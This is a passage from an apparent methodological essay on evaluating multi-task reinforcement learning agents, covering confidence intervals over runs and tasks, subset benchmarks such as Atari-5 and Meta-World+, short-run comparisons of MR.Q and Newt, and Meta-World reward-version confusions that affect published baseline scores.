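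The average can also vary less between runs than it would if task scores were independent. This happens when tasks compete for room in the network, because a run that does unusually well on some tasks will do worse on others.

Someone reporting an ordinary mean can average the 200 scores within each run and treat the five run averages as the data. This handles both cases without estimating σ_run. In the example, the run averages have a standard deviation of about 0.023, and dividing by √5 gives the correct standard error, 0.010. With only five averages, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, or ±0.028. Treating the 1,000 scores as independent would give ±0.009, a third as wide.

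### Resampling whole runs

The uncertainty of an interquartile mean or a performance profile has no equally simple formula, so researchers estimate it with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the existing results. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs separately for each task. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021) introduced a software library for this kind of analysis.

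Drawing scores separately for each task suits experiments in which every task has its own training runs, such as Martinez and colleagues' three games, because run 3 on Pong is then unrelated to run 3 on Boxing. A multi-task agent's scores from one run, however, share that run's luck. Drawing separately can combine the Pong score from run 3 with the Boxing score from run 1, which treats the shared luck as if it averaged out across tasks and makes the interval too narrow.

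The correction is to keep each run intact:

1. Arrange the scores in a table with one row per run and one column per task.
2. Draw as many rows as there are runs, with replacement, so that some rows may appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the mean, interquartile mean or profile from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

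Comparing Newt with the separate agents requires both methods. Newt's runs should be drawn whole, while the separate agents' runs can be drawn independently for each task. With the same illustrative numbers and five runs, the separate agents' average would have a standard error of about 0.005, half of Newt's, because their random variation isn't shared across tasks.

Resampling can't make up for too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs were too narrow even with their method. Resampling whole runs with replacement gives only ten distinct samples from three runs and 126 from five, ignoring order. For the plain mean of a handful of runs, the interval based on run averages is safer. McLean and colleagues used ten runs per method and reported interquartile means with 95 percent intervals, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

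### Comparing two methods

Most papers test whether one method beats another, so what matters is the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. If the two methods' runs are independent, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of the two methods' squared standard errors. If each method has a standard error of 0.010, the difference has a standard error of about 0.014, so a lead of 0.02 is not convincing.

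In the 200-task example, each method would need 11 runs for a lead of 0.02 to reach two standard errors. Someone who treated the task scores as independent would conclude that three runs were enough. For Newt, 11 runs would take about 2,400 GPU-hours.

A paired comparison can reduce this error. Researchers match each result of method A with a result of method B obtained under the same conditions and study the differences, so anything that affects both results equally cancels out. Martinez and colleagues ran every method with the same 30 random seeds. Matching seeds helps only if seeds that are good for one method also tend to be good for the other. Two different agents soon choose different actions and collect different experience, so their runs may have little in common by the end of training even if they share a seed.

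Their results show why the size of the error matters. CASTLE, their method, had the highest average in all three games. In Tag, it led the best rival by 10.67 points, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.3 for that lead if the runs are independent. In Adversary, it led by 0.33 points with a standard error of about 0.22, so chance could easily explain the lead. The differences between matched runs might show whether it does, but a table of means and standard deviations doesn't include them.

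Pairing scores by task nearly always makes a comparison more precise, because some tasks are hard for every method. The ten MMBench domains illustrate this if treated as a random sample of possible domains. After 100 million steps, the average gap between Newt and the separate agents is 0.27. The standard error of that gap is 0.073 if the calculation ignores that both scores come from the same domain, and 0.046 if it takes the gap within each domain first.

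Counting wins is another way to pair scores by task. In the later MMBench paper, MR.Q beat Newt on 17 of 28 new tasks. If the two agents were equally good and the tasks independent, MR.Q would have about a 17 percent chance of winning at least that many. The count alone is weak evidence that MR.Q is better, though the size of its lead adds to that evidence.

### New runs or new tasks

A confidence interval over runs shows how much the result might change if someone trained the agents again on the same tasks, while an interval over tasks shows how much it might change with a different set of similar tasks. If a paper doesn't specify which interval it reports, readers can't tell which kind of variation it covers.

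In *MarrBench*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether AI models that can see images and write code can solve 54 classic vision tasks, such as tracing the outlines of cells. They run each model once on each task and bootstrap over tasks, and they state that the resulting intervals reflect the choice of tasks and not variation between runs.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, with an interval from 56.3 to 73.9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2, with intervals from 51.3 to 69.2. These widths imply that a model's task scores have a standard deviation of roughly 33 points, so another set of 54 tasks could easily change the order. Tang and colleagues say the intervals don't settle the ranking of the top three. To compare two models, they resample the differences between the two models' scores on each task, so that shared difficulty cancels out.

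The same approach would be risky for a trained multi-task agent. If someone trained Newt once and resampled its 200 tasks, every resampled average would share the chance effects of that one training run, so the interval would not reflect how much results vary between runs. Measuring that variation requires more training runs.

Resampling tasks also assumes that they are a random sample from a larger collection, but MMBench contains families of near-copies. If the bootstrap draws tasks one at a time, it treats 17 picking tasks as 17 separate pieces of evidence about whether the result would hold elsewhere. Drawing whole families or domains is more cautious. With ten domains and the paired standard error of 0.046, the 95 percent interval for the gap of 0.27 is about 0.17 to 0.38.

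Which interval to use depends on the claim. "Method A beats method B on MMBench" concerns a fixed list of tasks, so the interval only needs to reflect variation over runs. "Method A is better at learning many control tasks" extends beyond that list, so the interval must also reflect variation over tasks. To compute this second interval, each bootstrap repetition can resample whole runs and then whole families of tasks.

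## Using fewer tasks or shorter runs

Someone without enough compute for a full comparison can train on fewer tasks, stop training earlier, do fewer runs or compare fewer methods. On Meta-World+, comparing five methods on 50 tasks with ten runs each takes about 1,250 GPU-hours. The table shows how much compute each cut would save on its own.

| Cut | GPU-hours left | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks instead of 50 | 600 | Shows less about how methods cope with many tasks |
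| Half as many steps per task | About 625 | Favors methods that learn fast at the start |
| Five runs instead of ten | 625 | 95 percent confidence intervals about 1.7 times as wide |
| Three methods instead of five | 750 | Leaves two methods untested |

Cutting the number of runs is usually the worst of these options in a large suite, because chance effects that all the tasks in a run share don't average out across tasks. Dropping a method doesn't harm the comparison of the others. Cutting tasks saves computing time only if the number of steps per task stays the same. MMBench fixes the total at 100 million steps, so an agent trained on half the tasks with that total would practice each one twice as much and need about the same computing time.

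### The 25-task sets in Meta-World+

McLean and colleagues recommend using their 25-task sets for preliminary experiments and reserving the full sets for finished methods. They built the smaller sets from the results of training on all 50 tasks, choosing 12 tasks that were solved and 13 that were not. They don't say which agent's results they used, or what success rate counted as solved.

A mix of solved and unsolved tasks leaves room for methods to do better or worse, but it can favor one method over another. Suppose agents A and B each solve 30 of a suite's 50 tasks, with 20 in common. A designer uses A's results to choose 25 tasks, drawing 12 at random from the 30 A solved and 13 from the 20 it didn't. A solves 12 of the 25, or 48 percent. B solves two-thirds of the first group and half of the second on average, for an average total of 14.5, or 58 percent. B seems ten points better, although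 both agents solve 60 percent of the full suite.

Weighting each group by its share of the full suite removes this bias. A then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, and B scores 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.60.

Training on 25 tasks is easier than training on 50, and weighting can't correct for that, so a 25-task test might not reveal that a network is too small for the full suite. Using a smaller set may matter less in meta-learning. MAML, which learns starting network weights that adapt quickly to new tasks, performed about equally well at every set size.

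McLean and colleagues don't report whether methods rank in the same order on the 25-task set as on the full suite. They did test three multi-task network designs on both the 10-task and 50-task sets with the newer rewards, and those results give some idea of how much rankings change with the number of tasks.

| Method | Success on 10 tasks | Success on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Soft modularization | 84.9% | 65.8% |
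| MOORE | 83.2% | 65.3% |
| PaCo | 73.6% | 58.4% |

The methods rank in the same order on both sets, and the 10-task runs take about a quarter of the time. But the top two methods are almost tied, and MOORE scores 72.0 percent on 50 tasks in another table in the same paper, which would put it first. The 10-task results were enough to identify the weakest method, but not the best.

### Choosing tasks that predict the full score

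Another way to choose a subset is to look for the tasks whose scores best predict the score on the whole suite. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, did this for the 57 standard Atari games. They estimated that one run of Rainbow, a well-known agent, on all 57 games took 13,680 GPU-hours, at ten days per game. At that rate, five games would take 1,200 GPU-hours.

Researchers had often picked their own games, and the choice can decide the result. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced MR.Q, compares it with Rainbow on many games. Among nine of them, from Alien to Berzerk, MR.Q scores higher on five and Rainbow on four. A comparison on only Assault, Asteroids and Bank Heist would have favored Rainbow. The agent in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) scored a median of 127.5 percent of human level over 56 games in a single run.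 Its median was 21 points higher on the 49 games for which all the competing methods had published scores.

Aitchison and colleagues replaced this kind of choice with a search:

1. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, each with results on at least 40 games.
2. They rescaled the scores so that random play scored 0 and a human 100.
3. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a regression that predicts an algorithm's median score over all the games from its scores on those five.
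4. They tested each regression on algorithms left out of the fitting and kept the set with the smallest error.

The regression has the form

log₁₀(1 + predicted median) = Σᵢ cᵢ · log₁₀(1 + sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score on game i, with negative scores set to 0, and cᵢ is the game's weight. The logarithm keeps games with huge scores from dominating. The search covered nearly four million sets and took about an hour on a 12-core computer, because it needed no new training.

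| Games used | Typical error in the predicted median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game | 27.4% |
| Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 13.7% |
| The same three, Double Dunk and Q*bert (Atari-5) | 10.4% |
| Atari-5 and five more games | 7.2% |
| Seven games from an early paper on DQN | 38.9% |

A single well-chosen game predicted the median better than the seven games the DQN researchers had picked. The 10.4 percent figure is probably optimistic, though, because it comes from the best of millions of candidate sets, and some of the 62 algorithms were versions of the same one.

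Aitchison and colleagues also tested Atari-5 on results from a paper they had not used to fit it. Atari-5's predictions for four algorithms were between 13 and 26 percent too low. It also ranked two of them in the wrong order, predicting medians of 96 and 95 when the true medians were 109 and 129. The errors were similar for all four, so scores relative to Rainbow were off by only 6.7 percent on average, and the paper's main conclusion would have been the same. Aitchison and colleagues therefore advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

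No subset of games can rank every pair of agents correctly. Two agents that do equally well on the chosen games will tie, even if one is better on a game left out. Aitchison and colleagues prove this, and also that a weighted sum with no negative weights never ranks an agent below one that it matches or beats on every game.

### Why older agents can mislead

The regression captured how scores on different games correlated among algorithms published by 2022. Most of those algorithms scored no better than chance on games where rewards are hard to find, so scores on those games helped little in predicting the median score, and Atari-5 predicts them poorly. A newer agent that explores much better could improve most on those games without the improvement showing in its Atari-5 score. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing such an agent on the hard games separately.

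Researchers still use the subset. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its new agent on Atari-5 with five runs per game, citing the subset's ability to predict overall performance. This is a fair way to compare agents on those five games, but extending the result to the other 52 assumes that the old correlations still hold for the new agent.

The best subset may also depend on the algorithm. Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *ARLBench*, used a similar regression to find small sets for comparing automatic hyperparameter tuning methods. They chose five of 21 environments for PPO, five of 13 for DQN and four of eight for SAC. Predictions from each subset had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 with results on the full set. The subsets differ partly because DQN and SAC can't run in every environment, so this is only weak evidence that algorithms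 need different subsets.

One training run on all three subsets takes 2.93 GPU-hours, compared with 7.12 on the full sets. Becktepe and colleagues recommend 320 such runs to evaluate one tuning method, so the subsets save about 1,340 GPU-hours per evaluation. Collecting the data used to choose the subsets took 32,588 GPU-hours, which the savings would offset after about 24 evaluations. Becktepe and colleagues also warn that a smaller set can make results more variable.

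Nobody could choose a subset of MMBench this way yet, because too few agents have published scores on all 200 tasks. Atari-5's weights wouldn't transfer either. MMBench includes four of the five games but not Q*bert, and it stops every game after 1,000 steps. Aitchison and colleagues advise against using Atari-5 when game length changes.

Someone who trains a separate agent for each game can train on only five games and get the same scores on them as in a full evaluation. But a multi-task agent, which shares one network across tasks, will usually score differently on five tasks if it trains on only those five instead of all 200. Training on all 200 and testing on five would give the right scores but save only testing time.

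The same limit applies to choosing each test based on earlier results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) studies how to decide which agent to test next and on which task, simulating the process with published scores of eight agents on 57 Atari games. This can greatly reduce the amount of testing when the agents are already trained, but another independent result for a multi-task training method requires another complete training run.

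### MR.Q and Newt at 10 million steps

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues kept MMBench's tasks but cut training from 100 million steps to 10 million. They compared Newt with MR.Q, both of which train an encoder by predicting future states and rewards. Newt also uses the predictions to plan each action, while MR.Q's policy chooses actions directly. The rest of MR.Q follows TD3, which trains a policy alongside two value networks.

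They trained each agent five times. One set of experiments compared the agents in each of the ten domains, apparently by training a separate agent per domain. Another trained a single agent on all 200 tasks. A budget of ten million steps would give each of MuJoCo's six tasks about 1.7 million steps, more than three times the 500,000 per task in a full MMBench run. The same budget spread over all 200 tasks gives each only 50,000.

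MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains. On the 200 tasks together, it scored 0.11 after 2 million steps, compared with 0.08 for Newt. Its lead then narrowed to between 5 and 8 percent, and the two agents finished with similar scores. The 200-task result is therefore evidence only that MR.Q learns faster early on.

MR.Q also scored higher than Newt on the 28 held-out tasks. It averaged 0.13 to Newt's 0.09 before any training on them, and 0.62 to Newt's 0.55 after 200,000 steps on each.

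In the five domains where Obando-Ceron and colleagues plotted scores against training time, MR.Q reached high scores sooner because it doesn't spend time on planning. They report a range of 12 to 60 hours per run on one A100, but no overall speedup. If every domain run fell in that range, the 100 runs (two agents, ten domains, five seeds) took 1,200 to 6,000 GPU-hours. Ten full-length runs of Newt on all 200 tasks would take about 2,200 GPU-hours on newer cards, so a study with short runs doesn't necessarily use less compute.

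### Plain TD3 and the missing detail about demonstrations

To test whether the encoder mattered, Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed it, leaving a version of TD3 that takes the raw observation and the 512 instruction numbers directly. MR.Q beat this version in three of the four domains they tried and did about as well in the fourth, which suggests that learning to predict helps.

But plain TD3 also matched or beat Newt in all four domains, and predictive learning can't explain that because TD3 doesn't use it. In contrast, Hansen and colleagues had found that Newt clearly beat FastTD3 across all 200 tasks after 100 million steps. The two studies differ in training length, number of tasks per agent and version of TD3, so the shorter training is only one possible reason for the different results.

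The published Newt also learns from demonstrations, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't say whether their version did. They write that all experiments followed Newt's training protocol, which implies that it did. But they also describe drawing training batches uniformly from one shared store of experience, which doesn't fit Newt's separate store of demonstrations. A score of 0.08 after 2 million steps also looks low for an agent that had already learned to imitate experts on every task.

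I think Newt probably trained without demonstrations, but the paper is unclear on this. If it trained without them, both agents had the same information, but the comparison didn't test the full version of Newt. If Newt had demonstrations and MR.Q didn't, MR.Q's results are more impressive than they look.

### What a short run measures

A short run measures how fast an agent learns at the start, which is useful when experience is hard to collect, but it is a poor guide to the agent's final performance. After 100,000 steps per task, MMBench's single-task agents had reached less than half their final average score. After 50,000 steps, most of the learning is still to come, and agents may not have started to improve on tasks with rare rewards.

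Stopping early also changes how a method designed for longer training works. The early restriction on Newt's planner fades between 2 million and 12 million steps, so a 10-million-step run on the same schedule would end with a fifth of it still in place. At its usual rate, Newt would update its weights about 750,000 times instead of 7.5 million. Its store of past experience holds 10 million steps, so the shorter run would never discard old experience or test the effect of losing it.

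Researchers can check for such effects by extending some of the runs. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps in selected experiments, and MR.Q still matched or beat Newt. This makes it less likely that MR.Q's advantage disappears soon after 10 million steps, though these runs were still shorter than the standard 100 million.

### A staged comparison

Short or small experiments are most useful for deciding which methods deserve a full evaluation. Suppose a group has 1,200 GPU-hours and 12 candidates, one of which is an established baseline. At the Meta-World+ timings of 12 hours for 25 tasks and 25 hours for 50, ten full runs of every candidate would take 3,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the budget equally would give each candidate four full runs. A staged plan uses it differently:

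1. **Screening:** train every candidate three times on the 25-task set, for 12 × 3 × 12 = 432 GPU-hours.
2. **Selection:** keep the baseline and the two other candidates with the highest average scores.
3. **Final:** train these three on all 50 tasks, with nine new seeds each, for 3 × 9 × 25 = 675 GPU-hours.
4. **Check:** train the best eliminated candidate three times on all 50 tasks, for 75 GPU-hours.

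The total is 1,182 GPU-hours, which leaves enough to repeat one screening run if it crashes. Running each finalist nine times instead of four makes the standard error of its score a third smaller. With the illustrative variation used earlier for the margin of error, a lead of about 0.03 would be two standard errors with nine runs per method, compared with about 0.04 with four.

Screening will sometimes eliminate the wrong candidate. With the same illustrative numbers, a candidate that is truly 0.03 better than another would score lower about 15 percent of the time. The fourth step gives some protection, because if the eliminated candidate does as well as the finalists on 50 tasks, the screening was unreliable and the group should report that.

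The final needs new runs because the screening winners were probably a little lucky, and including their screening scores would inflate their final results. The 50 tasks in the final include the 25 used for screening, so reporting the average on the other 25 separately shows whether the selection favored methods that suit the screening set. Aitchison and colleagues address the same problem by reserving three different games, Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yars' Revenge, for tuning and development.

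All of this works only if the group writes the rules before it sees any scores. The rules should cover the candidates and their settings, the task sets, the seeds, how to average the scores, how many candidates advance, and how to break ties. They should also say that the group repeats a run only if it crashes, not if it scores badly. Otherwise, it is easy to find a reason to advance a favorite method.

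MMBench has no standard smaller set of tasks, so a group could screen candidates with shorter runs. If compute is proportional to the number of steps, a Newt run of 10 million steps takes about 22 GPU-hours. Screening 12 similar candidates with three of these runs each would take 792 GPU-hours, and five full runs of each of three finalists would take another 3,300. Five full runs of all 12 candidates would take 13,200.

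Short runs favor candidates that improve quickly at first, so the group could reserve one of the three places for the candidate whose score rose most over the second half of screening. It would also have to decide in advance whether to compress schedules such as Newt's planner restriction into the shorter run or leave them unchanged. Leaving them unchanged makes the screening run identical to the first tenth of a full run.

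## Comparing with published results

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves a lot of compute, but the comparison is fair only if both agents faced the same tasks under the same rules. For example, Meta-World's developers rewrote its reward functions after release, and as late as 2024 a published comparison put scores from the old rewards next to scores from the new ones.

### Two sets of rewards under one name

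McLean and colleagues call the original reward functions V1 and their replacements V2. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step when the agent succeeds, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10.

The developers rewrote the rewards after users reported problems with them in a public discussion on the project's GitHub page. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) links to that discussion and to the exact revision of the code it used, to explain why its baselines score differently from those in the original paper. It also calls "v2" an informal name. Someone who installed Meta-World and cited it had no obvious reason to mention which version of the rewards it included.

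A citation doesn't identify the version either, because Yu and colleagues updated their paper in 2021 with the new rewards and results but kept the title. The 68.3 percent success rate of multi-task SAC on ten tasks comes from the 2021 text, so it is a V2 result. It also averages the highest success rate reached on each task, which makes it look better than a score taken at the end of training.

### What the reruns found

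McLean and colleagues reran three multi-task methods under both sets of rewards. Soft Modularization learns to send each task through a different mix of shared modules. PaCo combines weights that all tasks share with a few that belong to each task. MOORE combines several expert networks and keeps their outputs orthogonal. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks and source of the score | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
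|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| 10 tasks, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| 10 tasks, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 tasks, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| 50 tasks, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| 50 tasks, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

The published scores come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, which reports results for Soft Modularization on V1 rewards but for PaCo and MOORE on V2. On ten tasks, MOORE appeared to lead Soft Modularization by 16.9 points, but with both methods on V2, Soft Modularization leads by 1.7. PaCo's published lead over Soft Modularization was 13.6 points, but with both on V2, PaCo trails by 11.3.

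No single conversion factor can make published scores under the V1 and V2 rewards comparable, because the change in rewards affects each method differently. On ten tasks, moving from V1 to V2 adds 13.5 points to Soft Modularization, 21.8 to MOORE and 47.4 to PaCo. PaCo's gain is larger than the 11.3-point gap between the best and worst of these three methods under V2.

The reruns also have problems. A second table in the same paper gives PaCo's published score on ten tasks as 71.6, not 85.4. That table also gives MOORE a higher V2 score on 50 tasks, 72.0. With that score, MOORE would still beat Soft Modularization on 50 tasks, by 6.2 points instead of the published 11.9. The evidence for a reversal is therefore much stronger on ten tasks than on 50.

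McLean and colleagues also kept PaCo's original hyperparameters, which came from work with V2 rewards, so its collapse on V1 may partly reflect settings that don't suit large rewards. For example, PaCo leaves a task out of an update when that task's loss exceeds 3,000. With V1 rewards of up to 1,200 per step and a discount of 0.99, values can approach 120,000, and an error of less than 0.1 percent would exclude the task, compared with almost 8 percent under V2 rewards. McLean and colleagues don't say whether their version includes this rule, but a setting like this could easily fail when the rewards change.

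### Why the newer rewards are easier

The V1 reward function led the gripper through a fixed sequence of moving above the object, descending, closing its fingers, rising high enough to clear any wall, moving over the goal and descending again. The function also stored whether the fingers had already closed, so the reward could depend on something outside the current state, which breaks the Markov assumption.

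V2 builds each reward from conditions such as the gripper holding the object. Each condition contributes a number between 0 and 1 that levels off once the agent meets it. V2 combines these numbers and multiplies the result by 10, which keeps all 50 tasks on a similar scale.

McLean and colleagues attribute the higher scores mainly to this similar scale, since large differences in reward between tasks make it hard for one value network to learn them all. When they trained a multi-task version of SAC on ten tasks, V2 gave a far lower value-network loss and a higher success rate. The lower loss is weak evidence on its own, because smaller rewards reduce the loss even if the predictions are no better relative to the size of the rewards. V2 also changed the shape of the rewards, and its designers adjusted them until PPO could learn most of the tasks. Rerunning V1 with each task's rewards rescaled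 would show how much of the gain comes from scale.

The effect also depends on the kind of agent. In the meta-learning experiments, MAML did about equally well with both versions, but RL² did much worse with V1, probably because its network takes the raw reward as an input.

Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, trained seven methods on Meta-World's ten-task set, then distorted the reward of one task and trained the methods again. In one test, they replaced the window-opening reward r with eʳ. The success rate of a method that adds up the tasks' losses fell from 85 percent to 20 percent. One task in ten can account for at most 10 of those 65 points, so the distortion must have damaged learning on the other tasks too.

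Nash-MTL had the best score on the undistorted rewards, at 97 percent, but its training broke down under all three distortions that Murthy and colleagues tried. Their own method, which ignores the size of each task's gradient, came fifth of seven on the undistorted rewards and first in every distorted test. These distortions are artificial and more extreme than many reward changes, but the results show that editing one task can change how the methods rank.

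### A score nobody can reproduce

The published success rates for PCGrad, which adjusts the gradients of conflicting tasks, were 90 percent on ten tasks and 70 percent on 50. McLean and colleagues got 70.5 and 45.8 percent with the V1 rewards, which they associate with the original work. They note that another group had reported similar numbers in 2021. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.6 and 52.9 percent with V2 rewards.

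McLean and colleagues suspect that PCGrad's developers used a very early version of Meta-World that is no longer available, since the two projects date from about the same time. If so, the published scores may have been correct for that version, but nobody can check. A new method that scores 80 percent on ten tasks today would fall below PCGrad's published score but clearly above all of the reruns.

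To prevent more cases like this, Meta-World+ offers both the V1 and V2 rewards in the same software. McLean and colleagues chose this over designing a third set of rewards, which would have made all earlier scores harder to compare. However, task names in the new software end in "v3," as in "reach-v3," although no V3 rewards exist, and the paper's code examples specify a task set and a seed but not a reward version. A paper that reports results on "Meta-World v3" should therefore also name the rewards it used.

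Researchers can also run their own method on the older version of a benchmark. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) introduced a method called MoSS and tested it mainly on V2, but also on V1 because an earlier work had used only that version. Running one method again usually takes much less compute than rerunning every competitor. This approach works only if the older version still exists and the other settings match.

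### Settings that change the task

Even two reruns with the same rewards can disagree. He and colleagues and McLean and colleagues both tested Soft Modularization and PaCo with V2:

| Method | 10 tasks, McLean and colleagues | 10 tasks, He and colleagues | 50 tasks, McLean and colleagues | 50 tasks, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 84.9% | 74.5% | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| PaCo | 73.6% | 69.8% | 58.4% | 59.5% |

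Soft Modularization scores about ten points lower in He and colleagues' study on both sets, and PaCo overtakes it on 50 tasks. Chance could explain the change of order, because He and colleagues ran each method only five times and PaCo's scores varied a lot. The drop of about ten points on both sets looks more like a difference in setup. Meta-World studies vary in many ways, and the two papers don't contain enough detail to identify which difference is responsible.

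**Episode length.** He and colleagues lengthened episodes from 150 steps to 200 after testing the hand-written programs that come with Meta-World, one for each task. With 150 steps, 42 of the 50 programs succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and the one for Disassemble succeeded only 50 percent of the time. With 200 steps, all 50 exceeded 90 percent, and Disassemble reached 91 percent. A learned agent might work faster than the programs and score higher than they did at 150 steps, but one that copied them perfectly would run out of time in some episodes on at least eight tasks.

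A paper that reports only "success on MT10" could mean success with fixed goals or with goals that vary. An agent with a single fixed goal can succeed by repeating one motion, while an agent that meets a new position every time has to use the goal in its observations. In He and colleagues' experiments, the objects and goals move to new random positions at the start of every episode, whereas they describe the standard tasks as having fixed goals. Yu and colleagues' paper is ambiguous, because it says that object and goal positions are fixed in the 10-task and 50-task sets but also counts 50 variations of each task. McLean and colleagues test each task once at each of 50 goal positions, and add that the suite no longer has separate "fixed" and "conditioned" versions.

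He and colleagues train for 1.5 million steps per task, which comes to 15 million for ten tasks and 75 million for 50. Murthy and colleagues report 2 million steps in total for ten tasks, or 200,000 per task. By these descriptions, He and colleagues' agents had 7.5 times as much practice on each task, although 2 million is the larger reported figure. The 2 million may instead count rounds in which every task advances by one step. That would help explain how several methods in Murthy and colleagues' study reached 95 percent or more, while the unmodified methods in He and colleagues' study reached 63 to 75 percent.

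When Hansen and colleagues compare Newt with the single-task agents, they avoid this confusion by giving each budget both per task and in total.

**Action repeat.** MMBench's version of Meta-World repeats each action for two simulator steps, so an episode of 100 decisions lasts 200 steps. Episodes in the work by He and colleagues cover the same simulated time with 200 decisions. The MMBench agent has half as many chances to correct its movements, but it has a shorter sequence of decisions to learn. If the budget counts decisions, 500,000 MMBench steps cover a million simulator steps.

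He and colleagues removed code that normalized rewards, because it made results worse, and multiplied all rewards by 0.1. Murthy and colleagues used the same codebase with V1 tasks. Their eʳ distortion would be too large for ordinary computer arithmetic if r reached 1,200, so their agents may have trained on normalized rewards. If so, their V1 rewards would differ from those in McLean and colleagues' reruns.

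**Task list.** MMBench omits Shelf Place, so its Meta-World score covers 49 tasks instead of 50. Newt scores 0.50 on those 49, and including Shelf Place would put its average between 0.49 and 0.51. The omissions matter more for RoboDesk, where MMBench includes only six of the nine tasks. Newt's 0.38 on those six could correspond to anything from 0.25 to 0.59 over all nine.

Published lists of the ten tasks in MT10 differ on one task. Yu and colleagues' text gives the tenth as opening a box, while Murthy and colleagues list closing a window. Yu and colleagues' chart of all 50 tasks includes closing a box but not opening one, so the text is probably a mistake. Using the exact task names from the code would have prevented the confusion.

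The table compares three recent studies that all report success on Meta-World tasks.

| | Murthy and colleagues | He and colleagues | Hansen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks trained together | 10 | 10 or 50 | 200, including 49 from Meta-World |
| Decisions per episode | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Training steps per task, as described | 200,000 | 1.5 million | 500,000 |
| Reported success | Best checkpoint | Final policy | Success at the last step of an episode |

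These choices are all acceptable, since each study compares its own methods under one set of rules. Problems arise when someone compares numbers from studies that used different rules.

### How much tuning a baseline needs

Running every method under the same rules still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one method may have received much more attention than another. Hansen and colleagues started from a widely used implementation of PPO and found that its default settings performed poorly on MMBench. They changed several things:

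- They limited the policy's actions to the valid range with a smooth function, which made training more stable.
- They enlarged the network from 0.5 million weights to 3.5 million.
- They collected 128 steps from each environment before every round of learning.
- They used eight smaller batches and eight passes over the data in each round.
- They multiplied rewards by 0.1 and gave the value loss less weight.
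- They limited how far the policy and the value estimates could move in one round.

These changes roughly doubled PPO's score, so a new method that beat the default PPO by 50 percent would lose to the tuned version, even though both versions would be labeled "PPO" in a results table. Hansen and colleagues published learning curves for both versions, so readers can see the difference. They also published curves for FastTD3 with three settings for the number of steps of real reward in each value target. They describe the setting they chose, eight steps, as critical.

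More tuning might have improved PPO's results further, and nobody can prove that a baseline has reached its best possible score. But researchers can report how many settings they tried for each method, on which tasks, and how they chose among them.

McLean and colleagues advise researchers to run their own baselines instead of copying published numbers. Their study shows that rerunning a baseline can require retuning it, since settings chosen for one set of rewards may fail on another. The MoSS team could not reproduce the results of competing methods, which they blamed on Meta-World's sensitivity to hyperparameters, so they copied the published numbers. That is understandable, because a weak rerun can make a competing method look worse than it is, but a copied number may come from an evaluation with different rules. When the rerun and published results disagree, a paper can report both and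 identify which one its conclusions are based on.

Running a method's official code doesn't always reproduce its published results either. Murthy and colleagues used the default settings and instructions in the public code for FAMO, a competing method, but could not reproduce its published plots on a test problem with only two variables. They reported this in a footnote next to their own plots.

*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* saved compute by doing no hyperparameter search for either the baselines or the new method. This makes the tuning effort equal, but the comparison can still favor whichever method better suits the default settings.

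It makes sense to reproduce a published score under its original settings before changing anything. McLean and colleagues got 71.4 percent for Soft Modularization on ten tasks with V1 rewards, compared with the published 71.8 percent. This match suggests that their implementation is sound, which makes their V2 result of 84.9 percent much more credible.

Three runs per method are enough for the check to reveal a 13-point mismatch. In He and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of scores between runs on ten tasks was 2.3 points for Soft Modularization and 7.3 for PaCo. The average of three runs would therefore have a standard error of about 1.3 points for Soft Modularization and 4.2 for PaCo. At McLean and colleagues' speed of six hours per run, the check would take 18 GPU-hours per method. The researcher would then learn of a mismatch before spending 250 GPU-hours on ten runs with 50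 tasks.

### When the same seed gives a different run

A random seed should fix all the randomness in a run, including the network's initial weights and the agent's first exploratory actions. Murthy and colleagues found that repeating a run with the same seed did not always give the same training curve, because the multi-task codebase they had built on did not apply the seed to the random actions at the start of training. Small differences in the first ten steps grew into visibly different curves.

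He and colleagues used the same codebase, so their runs may have had the same problem. The problem doesn't invalidate either study's averages, because runs that differ by chance are still a fair sample of what the method does, and five or ten of them show how much the results vary. But nobody can recreate an individual run to find out why it failed. A paired comparison, which matches two methods by seed, also removes less noise if the seed doesn't control all the randomness.

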